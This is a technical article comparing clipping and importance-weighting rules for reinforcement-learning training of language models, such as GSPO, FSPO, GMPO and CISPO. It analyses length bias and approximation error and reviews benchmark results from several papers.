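Averaging can also hide large changes in individual tokens' probabilities. If one token's probability triples and another's falls to a third, their effects on the sequence ratio cancel. GSPO then keeps the response and gives both tokens a weight of about 1. If the response is good, GSPO continues to raise the probability of the token that has already tripled, whereas token clipping would stop.

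In bad responses, the same effect keeps pushing down tokens that are already improbable. Suppose a token's ratio has fallen to 0.01, but increases elsewhere keep the sequence ratio above 0.9997. Token clipping would drop the token, but GSPO gives it a weight of about 1. Similar weights made responses shrink towards zero length in one of Karaman and colleagues' tests of DISPO. GSPO is partly protected against this because it drops the whole response once enough of its tokens become less probable.

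### Short responses lose their gradient more often

Under GSPO's length normalisation, a fixed clip range drops short responses more often than long ones. Random changes in token ratios cancel less completely in a short response, so its sequence ratio varies more.

Mao and colleagues derive the size of this effect from a version of the central limit theorem. If $S$ is the logarithm of the full ratio, it is approximately normal with a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt L$. Its mean was close to zero in their experiments. GSPO clips when $|S|$ exceeds $\xi L$, where $\xi$ is the limit on the average log-ratio. Since this limit grows faster than the standard deviation, the probability of clipping falls with length:

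$$P(\text{clip})\approx2\Phi\Big(-\frac{\xi\sqrt L}{\sigma}\Big)$$

$\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A fixed limit on the full ratio has the opposite bias, because the standard deviation grows with length.

Mao and colleagues' method, Fair Sequence Policy Optimization (FSPO), makes the limit grow at the same rate as the standard deviation. It clips $S$ to between $-c\sqrt L$ and $c\sqrt L$, and Mao and colleagues recommend a $c$ of at least 0.03. The table shows estimates of how often a good response would lose its gradient under each rule. These use the normal approximation with $\sigma=0.0304$ and count only the upper limit. The fixed limit of 1.667 comes from their RLOO baseline, which clips the full ratio.

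| Length in tokens | GSPO, limit 1.0004 | Full ratio, limit 1.667 | FSPO, $c=0.03$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 34% | 30% | 16% |
| 4,000 | 20% | 40% | 16% |
| 10,000 | 9% | 43% | 16% |
| 16,000 | 5% | 45% | 16% |

The clipping rates in their training runs followed the same patterns. To summarise the unevenness, they define a length reweighting error:

$$\mathrm{LRE}=\frac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left|\frac{q(L)}{\bar q}-1\right|\right]$$

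The acceptance rate $q(L)$ is the share of responses of length $L$ that keep their gradient, and $\bar q$ is its average. If half of the responses are short with an acceptance rate of 60%, and the other half are long with a rate of 90%, the error is 0.1. Mao and colleagues measured errors of 0.264 for GSPO, 0.162 for RLOO and 0.037 for FSPO, excluding responses shorter than 1,000 tokens.

They also prove that a small error guarantees a minimum similarity between the directions of the clipped and true updates. In a favourable case, where clipping doesn't change the average gradient within any length and the gradients for different lengths all point the same way, the minimum cosine similarity is about 0.86 for FSPO's error and 0.31 for GSPO's. These are lower bounds, so GSPO's actual similarity may be much higher. The guarantee becomes weak or useless if clipping does change the average gradient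 within a length, which is likely when it removes the most extreme ratios.

Mao and colleagues tested the methods on two Qwen3 models with four updates per batch and responses of up to 18,000 tokens. The table shows average accuracy on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, at the best checkpoint and at the end of training.

| Method | 1.7B, best | 1.7B, last | 8B, best | 8B, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
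| GRPO | 27.06 | 26.37 | 47.66 | 47.05 |
| RLOO | 29.43 | 28.39 | 47.80 | 46.14 |
| GSPO | 28.17 | 28.17 | 46.97 | 46.83 |
| FSPO | 29.16 | 29.16 | 49.79 | 48.98 |

FSPO differs from GSPO in how it weights responses as well as how it clips them, so its lead over GSPO can't be credited to fairer clipping alone. FSPO weights a response by its full ratio, which can reach about 20 in a good response of 10,000 tokens before it is clipped, while GSPO's weights stay near 1. For example, if one token's probability triples in a good response of 1,500 tokens and the others don't change, GSPO drops the response, but FSPO keeps it and gives all its tokens a weight of 3. In bad responses, the full ratio has no upper limit, so Mao and colleagues cap it with a dual clip.

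RLOO is a better comparison because it also uses the full ratio. FSPO finished 2.84 points ahead of RLOO on the larger model and 0.77 ahead on the smaller one, although RLOO peaked higher on the smaller one. Raising RLOO's upper limit to 20 did not help, which suggests that FSPO's benefit does not come only from a higher limit. RLOO's responses also became extremely long and full of filler. Mao and colleagues suggest this happened because clipping removed too many of the penalties on long wrong answers. They trained with one random seed, so differences of a point or less are especially uncertain.

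### Clipping tokens before averaging

Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization (GMPO) avoids dropping whole responses by clipping the token ratios before it combines them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization*, maximise

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1G\sum_i A_i\Big(\prod_t\tilde r_{i,t}\Big)^{1/|y_i|}\Big],\qquad \tilde r_{i,t}=\begin{cases}\min(r_{i,t},\,e^{0.4})&A_i>0\\ \max(r_{i,t},\,e^{-0.4})&A_i<0\end{cases}$$

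The limits are about 0.67 and 1.49. When a token's ratio crosses its limit, the limit replaces it in the product as a constant, so the token gets no gradient but still affects the shared weight. In the correct response of the running example, GMPO clips 3.00 to 1.49, and the geometric mean becomes about 1.10. The first three tokens get this weight, and the fourth gets 0. In the wrong response, GMPO doesn't clip the high ratio, so all four tokens get 1.68, as in GSPO.

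Zhao and colleagues argue that GMPO is more stable because a geometric mean cannot exceed an arithmetic mean. For the ratios in the correct response, the arithmetic mean is 1.50 and the geometric mean is 1.315 before clipping. This inequality narrows the range of the objective but does not prove that its gradient has lower variance. A more direct argument is that the gradient weights all tokens equally, so an outlier ratio affects every token slightly instead of dominating the response.

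*One Ring to Rule Them All* treats the two kinds of mean as special cases of a power mean. *One Ring to Rule Them All* (2026) generalises the fixed choices made by GRPO and GMPO. A power mean with exponent $p$ is

$$M_p=\Big(\frac1L\sum_t r_t^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

The power mean of the token ratios is the arithmetic mean at $p=1$ and approaches the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0. Without clipping, each token's share of the total weight is proportional to $r_t^p$. In the correct response, the fourth token's share is 50% at $p=1$, about 37% at $p=0.5$ and 25% as $p$ approaches 0. We can therefore use $p$ to adjust how strongly an outlier counts, instead of having to choose between separate ratios and a fully shared one.

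With eight updates per batch, GMPO raised the average accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on five mathematics benchmarks to 63.4%, compared with 59.3% for GRPO. On a set of geometry problems with images, it raised a vision-language model's accuracy from 53.3% to 54.7%. GMPO also used a wider clip range than GRPO, so the change from an arithmetic to a geometric mean may not account for the whole gain.

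Zhao and colleagues found that token ratios stayed in a narrower range when they clipped individual tokens than when they clipped whole responses. But they used limits of $e^{-0.4}$ and $e^{0.4}$ in both cases. If these limits applied to the geometric mean, the allowed range was about a thousand times wider than GSPO's, so the test is little evidence of how GSPO behaves with its developers' settings.

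In *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared GSPO and GMPO directly by training Qwen3-30B-A3B with each method's recommended settings. Both methods averaged 76.4 on five mathematics benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues share the worry that GSPO discards too many useful tokens, but its average score in their test was no lower than GMPO's.

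### Soft limits inside a shared ratio

Soft Sequence Policy Optimization replaces GMPO's hard limits with a gradual reduction, much as SAPO does for separate token ratios. Glazyrina, Kryzhanovskiy and Ischenko (2026), in *Soft Sequence Policy Optimization*, pass each token ratio through a gate and then take the geometric mean of the results. The gate that worked best is

$$f(r)=\exp\Big(\tau\arctan\frac{\log r}{\tau}\Big)$$

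Each token's weight is the geometric mean of all the gates in the response multiplied by a factor of its own:

$$w(r)=\frac{1}{1+(\log r/\tau)^2}$$

The factor is 1 when the ratio is 1 and shrinks slowly as the ratio moves away from 1 in either direction. The table compares the weights in the running example, using temperatures of 0.5 for good responses and 0.6 for bad ones. Glazyrina and colleagues tried this pair and one other.

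| Method | Correct response, tokens 1 to 4 | Wrong response, tokens 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Token clipping | 1.00, 1.05, 0.95, 0 | 1.00, 1.05, 0.95, 8.00 |
| GSPO | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.68, 1.68, 1.68, 1.68 |
| GMPO | 1.10, 1.10, 1.10, 0 | 1.68, 1.68, 1.68, 1.68 |
| Soft Sequence Policy Optimization | 1.15, 1.14, 1.14, 0.20 | 1.21, 1.20, 1.20, 0.09 |

The outlier keeps a small gradient in both responses, and its neighbours keep nearly all of theirs. Glazyrina and colleagues chose a higher temperature for bad responses so that the weights of their outliers would shrink faster. But their formula has the opposite effect, because a higher $\tau$ makes $w(r)$ shrink more slowly. At a ratio of 3, $w(r)$ is about 0.17 with $\tau=0.5$ and 0.23 with $\tau=0.6$.

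They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems with responses of at most 512 tokens. The table gives accuracy with one answer per problem.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.9 | 56.6 | 10.0 |
| GRPO | 84.5 | 64.2 | 10.0 |
| SAPO | 82.8 | 58.6 | 10.0 |
| GMPO | 88.8 | 65.0 | 13.3 |
| Soft Sequence Policy Optimization, best gate | 91.6 | 66.6 | 20.0 |

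The best soft gate beat GMPO by two problems out of 30 on AIME 2025. The four other gates that Glazyrina and colleagues tested scored close to GMPO, with 88.9 to 89.6 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and 63.8 to 65.8 on MATH-500. Most of the evidence for preferring a soft gate to GMPO's hard limits therefore comes from the best gate.

SAPO's low scores may also reflect its settings. In all three pairs of temperatures that Glazyrina and colleagues list for it, the temperature is higher for positive advantages than for negative ones. Gao and colleagues found this order markedly unstable.

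Their paper also gives figures for three larger Qwen3 models, including one with mixture-of-experts layers. However, in the limitations section they describe this as "a calibrated transfer study rather than completed training on all settings", so we should not treat the figures as measured results.

### One ratio for each part of a response

Another compromise is to divide a response into segments and compute a ratio for each. One version, Subsentence-level Policy Optimization (SSPO) by Yang, Chen and colleagues, splits a response at blank lines, takes the geometric mean of the token ratios in each segment, and clips each segment separately.

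Suppose the first two tokens of the correct response in the running example form one segment and the last two form another. The segments' ratios are about 1.02 and 1.69. With a clip range of 0.8 to 1.2, the first two tokens keep their gradient, but the third still loses its gradient along with the outlier in its segment.

SSPO also widens the range for segments in which the old policy was uncertain. If $H$ is the average entropy of the tokens in a segment, the limits are

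$$b_{\text{high}}=\min(1+\alpha+H,\ \gamma),\qquad b_{\text{low}}=\max\big(0,\ \min(1-H,\ \beta)\big)$$

For the smaller of two Qwen2.5-Math models, Yang and colleagues set $\alpha=0$, $\beta=0.8$ and $\gamma=1.75$. A segment with an average entropy of 0.3 then has a range of 0.7 to 1.3, while one with an entropy of 0.05 has a range of 0.8 to 1.05. They added the two changes to GSPO one at a time and averaged accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks:

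| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GSPO | 44.42 | 53.75 |
| With segment ratios | 45.54 | 53.99 |
| With segment ratios and entropy-based limits | 46.72 | 56.00 |

Segment ratios alone added 1.12 points on the smaller model and 0.24 on the larger one. Changing $\gamma$ from 1.70 to 1.75 raised the smaller model's average by 2.12 points, so gains of this size may be partly chance. Splitting at full stops gave 43.71, below GSPO, so the choice of segment also matters. Yang and colleagues took the best score from checkpoints tested every ten steps, and their GSPO baseline may have had an unsuitable clip range.

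HISPO (Hierarchical Importance-Sampling Policy Optimization; Lai-Dang and Shin, 2026) splits a response into segments at points where the old policy was most uncertain. It computes the entropy at each token, smooths it, and places boundaries at high peaks that are at least a set number of tokens apart, 64 by default. Each segment gets its own ratio and its own clipping decision.

HISPO also gives segments with higher entropy a larger share of the response's advantage and divides each share equally among the segment's tokens, which introduces another length effect. If a response has one segment of 64 tokens and another of 640 with the same average entropy, each segment gets half of the advantage, so a token in the shorter segment gets ten times as much as one in the longer segment.

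Lai-Dang and Shin trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with LoRA, a technique that updates only a small set of added parameters. HISPO's accuracy averaged about 28.5% over six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 27.1% for GSPO. When they generated new answers from the same checkpoints, the lead shrank to 0.25 points, with a 95% interval from −1.48 to 2.01. On three of the benchmarks, a minimum of 64 tokens between boundaries gave an average accuracy of 43.55%, while a minimum of 128 gave 41.16%, slightly below GSPO's 41.72%. Lai-Dang and Shin did not compare entropy-based boundaries with random or evenly spaced ones, or test the segment ratios without the entropy weighting.

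## How far is each update from the true policy gradient?

Separate token ratios, segment ratios and shared ratios all stand in for one exact correction, the product of every token ratio in the response. This product equals the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. With it as the weight, responses from the old policy give the correct gradient on average:

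$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\Big(\prod_{s}r_s\Big)A\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

All tokens in a response share this weight, which is about 2.99 for the correct response in the running example. The current policy is about three times as likely as the old policy to generate that response, so all four tokens should count about three times as much, including the three whose own ratios are close to 1.

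### Why the exact correction is unusable

The product of the token ratios grows or shrinks exponentially with the length of the response. For two 1,000-token responses, it is about 21,000 if every ratio in the first is 1.01 and about 0.00004 if every ratio in the second is 0.99. The first response would count nearly 500 million times as much as the second, although no token's probability has changed by more than 1%.

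Real token ratios fall both above and below 1, so they partly cancel when multiplied, but their product still varies too much. If the logarithm of the product is normally distributed with variance $v$, $n$ weighted responses estimate an average about as precisely as $ne^{-v}$ unweighted ones. With the spread that Mao and colleagues measured, a batch of 1,000 responses would be equivalent to about 400 at a length of 1,000 tokens, 25 at 4,000 tokens, and less than one at 10,000. A few responses would then determine the whole update. FSPO and the RLOO baseline use the product, but with a clip that drops many of the responses for which it is extreme.

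### The token objective as a first-order approximation

Alibaba's Qwen team, which had introduced GSPO in July 2025, published a justification for separate token ratios that December. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, write each ratio as $r_t=1+\delta_t$, where $\delta_t$ is small, and multiply out the product:

$$\prod_t(1+\delta_t)\approx1+\sum_t\delta_t$$

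The approximation neglects every term that multiplies two or more deviations. The right-hand side depends on the parameters only through the sum of the token ratios, so its gradient is

$$\nabla\Big(1+\sum_t\delta_t\Big)=\sum_t\nabla r_t=\sum_t r_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

This is the gradient of the unclipped token objective, with each token weighted by its own ratio. Improving the token objective should therefore improve the expected reward of whole responses if the two policies are close.

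| Token ratios | Exact product | First-order estimate | Geometric mean (GSPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens at 1.01 | About 21,000 | 11 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 tokens at 0.99 | 0.00004 | −9 | 0.99 |
| 1.00, 1.05, 0.95, 3.00 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 1.32 |
| 1.00, 1.05, 0.95, 8.00 | 7.98 | 8.00 | 1.68 |

A single outlier hardly affects the accuracy of the estimate, because each neglected term is a product of at least two deviations. But many small deviations make the estimate very inaccurate. In the first row, about 500,000 pairs of tokens each contribute 0.0001 to the neglected terms, so the estimate of 11 omits about 50 from these pairs. In the second row, the estimate is negative, which is impossible for a ratio of probabilities. For the estimate to be accurate, the sum of the deviations over the response must be small, not just each deviation. Mao and colleagues' figures suggest that the sum often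 isn't small in responses of several thousand tokens.

The gradient is less accurate than the estimate. To first order, the exact weight on a token is 1 plus the sum of the deviations of all tokens in the response, but the token objective includes only the token's own deviation. In the first row, that makes the weight 1.01 instead of 11. The objective omits the deviations of earlier tokens, which determine how often the current policy reaches this point in the response, and of later tokens, which determine how likely it is to succeed from there.

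Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, give a general bound on the resulting error. They describe PPO as a policy gradient that drops all but one of the importance ratios, clips the remaining one and keeps using the old policy's advantages. If $g$ is the resulting average gradient, then

$$\big\|\nabla J(\theta)-g(\theta,\theta_{\text{old}})\big\|\le\kappa\,\|\theta-\theta_{\text{old}}\|$$

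The bias is zero at the old policy and grows at most in proportion to the distance between the current and old parameters. The constant $\kappa$ depends on the problem, and nobody has measured it for a language model. The proof assumes that clipping removes every token outside the range, whatever the sign of its advantage. This is true of ABC-GRPO but not of PPO.

Döring and colleagues use this bound to derive a limit on the size of the gradient that remains after training with exact gradients and $K$ updates per batch. One part of the limit shrinks in proportion to $1/K$, because more updates make more progress. The other part comes from the bias and grows in proportion to $(K-1)(2K-1)$. With the same step size and number of batches, going from 4 to 16 updates per batch cuts the first part to a quarter and multiplies the second by about 22. More updates per batch therefore help only if the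 steps are small enough to keep the second part minor.

### Staleness and engine mismatch

The current policy can differ from the one that generated the responses because of staleness or engine mismatch. Writing $\mu_{\text{old}}$ for the old policy's probabilities in the inference software, Zheng and colleagues split the ratio into two factors:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu_{\text{old}}}=\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}}\times\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}$$

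The first factor measures mismatch and the second measures staleness. Suppose the inference software gave the fourth token of the correct response a probability of 0.008, while the training software gives it 0.01 with the same parameters and 0.03 after several updates. The full ratio is 3.75, the product of 1.25 for mismatch and 3.00 for staleness. The first-order approximation needs both factors to be close to 1. Generating a new batch after every update removes staleness but not mismatch. Even the same software can return different probabilities for the same input, because developers often choose its numerical routines for speed over consistency.

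### Two verdicts on the token objective

The December derivation conflicts with the team's earlier view in the GSPO paper, where Zheng and colleagues called GRPO's objective "ill-posed" because each token ratio relies on a single sample of the next token. They had seen training runs collapse and fail to recover, even after they returned to an earlier checkpoint and retuned the clip range.

Calling the token objective "ill-posed" in principle goes too far. The ratio for a single sampled token is noisy but correct on average, and the objective's gradient is exact at the old policy. The July argument that a reward for a whole response should be corrected at the level of the whole response is stronger, because the exact weight is the same for every token in the response.

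GSPO does not make that correction, however. To first order, the geometric mean of the token ratios in GSPO and their arithmetic mean in GRPO are both $1+\frac1L\sum_t\delta_t$, so the two objectives agree to that order without clipping. When ratios are close to 1, any large advantage of GSPO over GRPO must come mostly from what it clips.

The December argument doesn't fully support GRPO either. It supports a sum over tokens, weighted to correct for both staleness and mismatch, whereas the original GRPO divides by response length and doesn't correct for mismatch. The December experiments also don't show that token clipping is better than GSPO's rule, which clips whole responses. The team found that token clipping worked well enough and left the comparison to future work.

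### What each rule leaves out

The token objective is already biased, and each clipping rule adds a different bias. The table shows the rules' weights in the running example, with a clip range of 0.8 to 1.2 for token clipping, $c=3$ for dual clipping and a cap of 5 for weight clipping.

| Rule | Correct response, tokens 1 to 4 | Wrong response, tokens 1 to 4 | Departure from the exact weight |
|---|---|---|---|
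| Exact product | 2.99 for all | 7.98 for all | None |
| Token ratios, no clipping | 1.00, 1.05, 0.95, 3.00 | 1.00, 1.05, 0.95, 8.00 | Ignores the other tokens' ratios |
| Token clipping | 1.00, 1.05, 0.95, 0 | 1.00, 1.05, 0.95, 8.00 | Also omits terms |
| Dual clipping | 1.00, 1.05, 0.95, 0 | 1.00, 1.05, 0.95, 0 | Also omits terms, including large penalties |
| Weight clipping | 1.00, 1.05, 0.95, 3.00 | 1.00, 1.05, 0.95, 5.00 | Also shrinks large terms |
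| Geometric mean, no clipping | 1.32 for all | 1.68 for all | Uses a different quantity |

Token clipping omits only terms that would move the policy further from the old one, so its bias tends to keep the two close. Dual clipping also omits some terms that would move the policy back toward the old one. Weight clipping preserves the direction of each token's contribution, but the total can still point in a different direction from the true gradient because only the largest terms shrink.

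Widening the limits gradually removes all three biases and leaves the unclipped token objective. But the geometric mean's bias doesn't depend on the clip range. GSPO gives a weight of about 1.0003 to a 4,000-token response that has become three times as probable, and a wider range won't bring that weight closer to 3.

All these biases disappear when every ratio is 1, apart from any uncorrected engine mismatch.

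### Dividing by response length

GRPO has another bias that remains even when the responses come from the current policy. The true policy gradient adds up the terms for all tokens in a response, but GRPO divides this sum by the response's length. A token in a response of 1,000 tokens therefore counts four times as much as one in a response of 4,000. This favours short responses among correct answers and weakens the penalty per token for long wrong ones. GSPO's gradient includes the same division by length.

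CISPO divides by the group's total token count, which scales all responses to a prompt by the same factor. This changes the relative weight of different prompts, but not of responses to the same prompt. Dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards also changes the relative weight of prompts.

Zheng and colleagues tested length normalisation with MiniRL, an algorithm that does neither kind of division. It has the form of CISPO with MiniMax's optional mask. Its weight is the full ratio, including engine mismatch, capped at 5, and the mask's range is 0.8 to 1.27.

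The experiment trained a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on 4,096 mathematics problems, with 1,024 responses per update and up to 32,768 tokens per response. The inference software used 8-bit numbers and the training software used 16-bit numbers, to make the mismatch large. Each batch was used for only one update, so there was no staleness, the mask had no effect, and the weight corrected only for mismatch.

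MiniRL had the highest accuracy and the most stable training. Adding length normalisation kept training stable but lowered accuracy on 90 competition problems from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025. Removing the mismatch weight made entropy fall sharply and training collapse rapidly.

The lower accuracy fits the prediction that length normalisation biases the gradient, but this evidence comes from training curves for one model. Dividing by length also makes the gradient much smaller, so smaller steps could explain part of the difference unless the optimiser compensates. The collapse is stronger evidence that an importance weight can be essential, at least when the two engines' probabilities differ this much.

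### Training without importance weights

Experiments on staleness suggest the opposite. In *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed the importance weight from GRPO but still used the ratio to decide which tokens to clip. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics problems with data of different ages. With a clip range of 0.8 to 1.2, the weighted and unweighted versions performed almost identically, but training collapsed when they removed both the weight and clipping.

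A much wider range of 0.4 to 3.0, again without weights, sped up learning without harming stability, except in a stress test where all the data came from the initial model. GRPO with the narrow range did not catch up even with a higher learning rate.

Yao and colleagues made the same change to GSPO, training the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B with eight updates between parameter transfers to the generator. The learning curves with and without the sequence ratio as a weight mostly overlapped, a result they call preliminary. The overlap is unsurprising because the clip limits were 0.9994 and 1.0008, so a response whose ratio fell between them had nearly the same weight in both versions.

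The result is more informative for GRPO, because weights between 0.8 and 1.2 can differ noticeably and GRPO doesn't cap high ratios in bad responses. This result agrees with the test by Wang, Liu and colleagues, in which GRPO reached comparable accuracy with every ratio fixed at 1. A possible explanation is that, in the first-order expansion, the token's own ratio supplies only one of the many deviations in the exact weight, so removing it need not make the gradient much worse.

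Yao and colleagues also derive the unweighted update without assuming that the current policy generated the data. They start from the policy that maximises the reward minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence from the current policy $\pi_k$. For any two responses to a prompt, that policy satisfies

$$R_1-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_k(y_1\mid x)}=R_2-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_k(y_2\mid x)}$$

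The loss is the squared difference between the two sides, summed over all pairs in a group. One gradient step on this loss, starting from $\pi_k$, is proportional to $\sum_i(R_i-\bar R)\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x)$, where $\bar R$ is the group's mean reward. This is the basic policy gradient with a group baseline and no importance weights.

The derivation doesn't guarantee that the update leads to the best policy. In Yao and colleagues' counterexample, three actions have rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, and a fixed data source chooses them with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The unweighted update changes their logits by −0.174, 0.132 and 0.042, so the policy settles on the second action although the third is better. For a policy that currently chooses all three equally often, exact importance weights would make the changes about −0.20, 0.07 and 0.13, which favour the best action. Importance weights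 matter when the data come from a very different policy. Recent versions of the same model may be close enough to the current policy for clipping alone to suffice.

### Regularisation or correction

Clipping removes terms from the estimate, which usually takes it further from the token objective, so clipping is hard to defend as a correction. Yao and colleagues instead regard it as regularisation that limits how far the policy may move.

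Their other clipping experiments support this view. A rule that dropped every token whose ratio was outside 0.8 to 1.2, regardless of the sign of the advantage, learned quickly at first but tended to collapse later. A variant balanced speed and stability better. It restored the gradients that pull tokens back when their ratios are below 0.4 or above 3.0. ABC-GRPO uses the first rule and improved accuracy in Liu and Chen's experiments, so the rule's success seems to depend on the set-up.

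A theoretical analysis gives clipping a narrower role. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure how easily a policy finds the best responses to a prompt, the set $\mathcal Y_x^\star$:

$$\mathcal C_\pi=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal Y_x^\star\mid x)}\right]$$

Response coverage is the average number of attempts a model needs to generate a best response, so lower is better. Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which the initial model needs at most six attempts on average. Following the exact policy gradient raises the expected reward at every step, but makes the best response exponentially rare before training recovers. A fixed KL penalty for leaving the initial model does not prevent this. An unbiased gradient therefore does not guarantee efficient training, and a method's distance from the true gradient is an incomplete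 measure of its quality.

Huang and colleagues' remedy is to penalise KL divergence from a reference policy, which they reset to the latest policy after each round of updates. They first analyse a simplified PPO with this penalty and importance ratios but no clipping. For policies that apply a trainable linear layer to fixed features, a strong enough penalty keeps the ratios within constant limits, so clipping at similar limits would have no effect.

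Clipping becomes useful in their second version, which allows more complex policies whose ratios the penalty may not control. A few huge ratios could then dominate the estimate, and averaging them out would take a very large batch. With clipping, the required batch size depends on the clip range instead of the largest ratio. Clipping is used alongside the penalty, which still determines each round's target policy.

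The clip range should therefore depend on the strength of the penalty. If rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, and the penalty is $1/\eta$ times the KL divergence, the analysis uses a range from $e^{-2\eta R_{\max}}$ to $e^{2\eta R_{\max}}$. With $\eta=1/R_{\max}$, this is about 0.14 to 7.4. An upper limit of 1.2 would correspond to a penalty about 11 times as strong. These limits apply to the ratio for a whole response, so they are not recommendations for token clipping. For comparison, FSPO's upper limit on the same ratio is about 6.7 for a response of 4,000 tokens.

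Yao and colleagues used no KL penalty in their experiments, and clipping alone prevented collapse. Colletti and Holzinger's result helps to reconcile this with the theory, because token clipping has the same gradient as a KL penalty that is zero inside the clipping range and switches on at its edge. Such a penalty can restrain the policy but gives it no target inside the range. Clipping is therefore better described as regularisation, while importance weights provide the correction. That correction seems to matter more for a large engine mismatch than for mild staleness.

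Huang and colleagues' guarantees assume that training nearly solves the optimisation problem in each round, but trainers often make only one to four updates per batch. For the version with clipping, they bound the number of samples but not the number of gradient steps needed when the clip is active. They also treat a response as a single unit, so their analysis doesn't show whether it is better to clip tokens or whole responses.

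## Does the clipping rule change how well the model ends up performing?

A better clipping rule could make a model learn faster or reach a higher final level of performance. Most comparisons stop after a fixed number of steps, so they can't separate the two. In MiniMax's test, CISPO matched DAPO's score in half the steps, which shows faster learning but not whether DAPO would have caught up with more training.

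Khatri, Madaan and colleagues tried to measure the final level of performance directly in Meta's ScaleRL study, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (October 2025). They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to compare training recipes, and their two results about clipping seem to conflict. CISPO and GSPO clearly beat DAPO in a basic recipe, but in the finished recipe CISPO and DAPO reached almost the same final level.

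### Separating the ceiling from the speed

Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, on about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held out 1,000 of these problems. Every 100 steps, the model answered each held-out problem 16 times, and the average share of correct answers gave the pass rate. They then fitted a curve to the pass rate $R_C$ after $C$ GPU-hours of training:

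$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the initial pass rate and $A$ is the ceiling, the pass rate that the curve approaches as training continues. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount of training after which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. For the full ScaleRL recipe, the fit gave $A=0.61$, $B=1.92$ and $C_{\text{mid}}=2{,}542$ GPU-hours. According to this curve, the model makes 90% of its total gain in 8,000 GPU-hours and 97% in 16,000.

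The fit excludes roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the pass rate rises almost linearly. Khatri and colleagues checked the method by fitting the curve to the first half of a run and comparing its prediction with the second half. In their longest run, of 100,000 GPU-hours, the curve predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the pass rate levelled off near 0.65. A power law, the usual choice for predicting pre-training results, gave an implausible ceiling of 1.0 on the same data.

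Khatri and colleagues trained the full recipe three times to measure how much its ceiling varies by chance. The fitted ceilings varied by at most 0.015, so they treat differences within 0.02 as ties. This margin is probably too small for other recipes, because the full recipe trains unusually steadily. Even the full recipe sometimes exceeded it. With 8 responses per prompt instead of 16 and the same total batch, its ceiling was 0.585 instead of 0.610, though they regard the two curves as essentially the same.

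### CISPO and GSPO against DAPO

Khatri and colleagues compared losses by changing only the loss in a basic recipe. The recipe was GRPO without a KL penalty, with DAPO's wider upper bound and asynchronous generation. Their version of DAPO left out the rule for replacing uninformative prompts, so it differed from CISPO only in how it treated the importance ratio.

CISPO and GSPO both reached a much higher ceiling than DAPO. CISPO's pass rate kept rising almost linearly for longer and was slightly above GSPO's late in training, so Khatri and colleagues chose CISPO for ScaleRL.

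These ceilings are less certain than those of the full recipe because the runs were shorter and varied in length. The basic recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, while DAPO with an upper bound of 1.26 lasted about 5,000 and CISPO about 7,000. With a measurement roughly every 150 GPU-hours and the first 1,500 excluded, DAPO's curve is fitted to about 23 points and CISPO's to about 37.

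The instability may also have lowered DAPO's fitted ceiling. In the basic recipe, responses grew until more than 10% of them were cut off at the length limit, and runs with that many cut-off responses usually got worse and did not recover. A curve fitted to a run that is starting to fail will level off early, so DAPO's low ceiling may not be the best a model can reach with token clipping.

### How much the clip range matters

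When Khatri and colleagues raised DAPO's upper clipping bound, the level at which performance plateaued rose to a maximum and then fell. They found this striking because most settings of this kind affect only how fast the model learns. They settled on 1.26, between GRPO's usual 1.2 and DAPO's published 1.28.

CISPO performed about equally well with caps of 4, 5 and 8, and the running example suggests why. The choice among these caps changes only the weight of the fourth token of the wrong response, which is 4.00, 5.00 or 8.00. The fourth token of the correct response keeps its weight of 3.00. The choice therefore matters only for tokens with ratios above 4, which are very rare in practice. Moving DAPO's bound from 1.20 to 1.28 determines whether tokens with ratios in that interval get any gradient, and those tokens are much more common.

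The tests of the two rules were therefore not equally demanding. A cap of 1.2 or 2 would test CISPO's robustness better, since it would change the weights of many more tokens. Karaman and colleagues' runs collapsed with any cap below about 100, which is also evidence that CISPO needs some tuning. Still, a trainer who picks any cap between 4 and 8 probably has less to worry about than one who has to find the right upper bound for DAPO.

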